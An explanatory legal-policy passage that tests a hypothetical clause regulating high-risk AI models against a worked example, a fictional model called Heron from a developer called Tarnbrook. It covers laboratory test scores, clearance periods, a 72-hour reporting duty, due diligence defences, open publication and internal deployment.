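The safe harbour in the fourth paragraph is a version of the permit shield, but the developer must also report bad news. The due diligence defence uses the wording of British financial law. A company can be convicted without proof of what it knew, as under the Canadian approach in *Sault Ste. Marie*, but nobody can be imprisoned without proof of knowledge. This should make the clause less vulnerable to the arguments in *Staples* and *Ruan*.

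### Heron under the combined clause

Suppose an approved laboratory tests Heron in January. Heron gives usable help on 300 of the 1,000 requests with its safeguards off, which makes it a covered model, and on 8 with them on. The Regulator receives the report on 31 January and does not object, so Heron gains clearance on 2 March.

| What happens | Has Tarnbrook committed an offence? |
|---|---|
| **Tarnbrook releases Heron on 20 February, before the 30 days are up** | Yes, although Heron passed the test |
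| **It releases Heron on 2 March, and a government laboratory scores it at 14 in April** | No, but the Regulator can give notice that it is withdrawing clearance |
| **It repeats the test in April, gets 240 and tells the Regulator the next day** | No, unless it keeps Heron on sale after clearance ends or defies a stop order |
| **It gets 240 and tells nobody** | Yes, once 72 hours have passed, and anyone responsible who knew could go to prison |
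| **The limit falls to 5 in June, when Heron scores 6** | No, until its clearance runs out the following March |
| **It releases a version retrained in May outside the change plan** | Yes, unless it proves due diligence |

The second row is the dispute over scores of 8 and 14 that could have filled a criminal trial. Under the combined clause, the Regulator can settle it by running more tests, and Tarnbrook has 14 days to improve its safeguards or withdraw Heron. (If the Regulator acted on a single unlucky run, Tarnbrook would need a way to challenge the result, so a full statute would have to provide for that appeal as well.)

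The 72-hour rule gives Tarnbrook a strong reason to report a bad result, but it also gives a less scrupulous company a reason not to repeat the test, since without retesting it won't find new evidence that it has to report. The Regulator could deal with this by making regular retesting a condition of the change plan.

Due diligence would matter if the laboratory tested an old copy of Heron by mistake, leaving the version on sale without clearance. Tarnbrook would have a good defence if it had sent the right files and checked the version number on the report, but it would probably be guilty if nobody there had opened the report.

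A cloud provider that had checked the Regulator's register could rely on its reasonable belief that the model had clearance. A student who copied Heron's files to a public website without thinking about clearance would have no such belief to rely on, and might also struggle to prove due diligence. A $100,000 fine seems harsh for that student, so a legislature might prefer to convict people other than the developer only if they knew that the model had no clearance.

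Openly published models would do badly on the test, because the laboratory would have to test them with their refusals removed. Heron scores 300 without its refusals and fails. The clause would in effect ban anyone from openly publishing a model as capable as Heron, which many researchers would consider too great a sacrifice.

If Heron were good at attacking hospital networks, the Regulator could use a stop order, because Heron is already a covered model. It could not stop a different model that was equally good at hacking but very poor at biology, because the Schedule lists no danger level for hacking, so somebody still has to keep the Schedule up to date. The safe harbour also makes a careless laboratory or an overworked Regulator more harmful, because a model that nobody examined properly gets the same protection as one that passed a thorough review.

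The clause doesn't cover models that a developer uses only internally. The coalition whose September 2026 letter ARI published wanted models examined more before both internal and external deployment, partly because of incidents with unreleased models. Extending "deploy" to internal use would be simple to draft, but Tarnbrook's researchers would then have to wait 30 days to use their own model and might be unable to do the testing needed for clearance. A better rule might let them use it immediately in a secure test environment if they told the Regulator first.
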